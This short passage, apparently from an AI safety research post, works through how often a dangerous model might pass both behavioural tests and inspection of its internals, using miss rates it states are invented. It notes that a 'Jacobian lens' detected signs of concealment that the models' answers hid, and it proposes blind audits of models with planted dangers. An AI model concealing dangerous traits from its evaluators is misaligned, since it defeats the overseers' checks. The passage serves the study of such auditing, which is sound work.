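Suppose one new model in 100 is dangerous, that capability and behaviour tests miss a tenth of the dangerous ones, and that inspection of model internals also misses a tenth. If the misses are independent, one dangerous model in 100 passes both checks. With a dozen new models a year, a dangerous model would pass both about once in 830 years. If inspection instead misses half of the dangerous models that the tests miss, one would pass both about once in 170 years. The Jacobian lens gives some reason to hope that the two checks don't always fail together, because it picked up signs of concealment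 that the models' answers did not show. These miss rates are invented. To measure the real ones, researchers would have to plant dangers in many more than two models, give the models to auditors who don't know what to look for, and count how many of the dangers the auditors miss.
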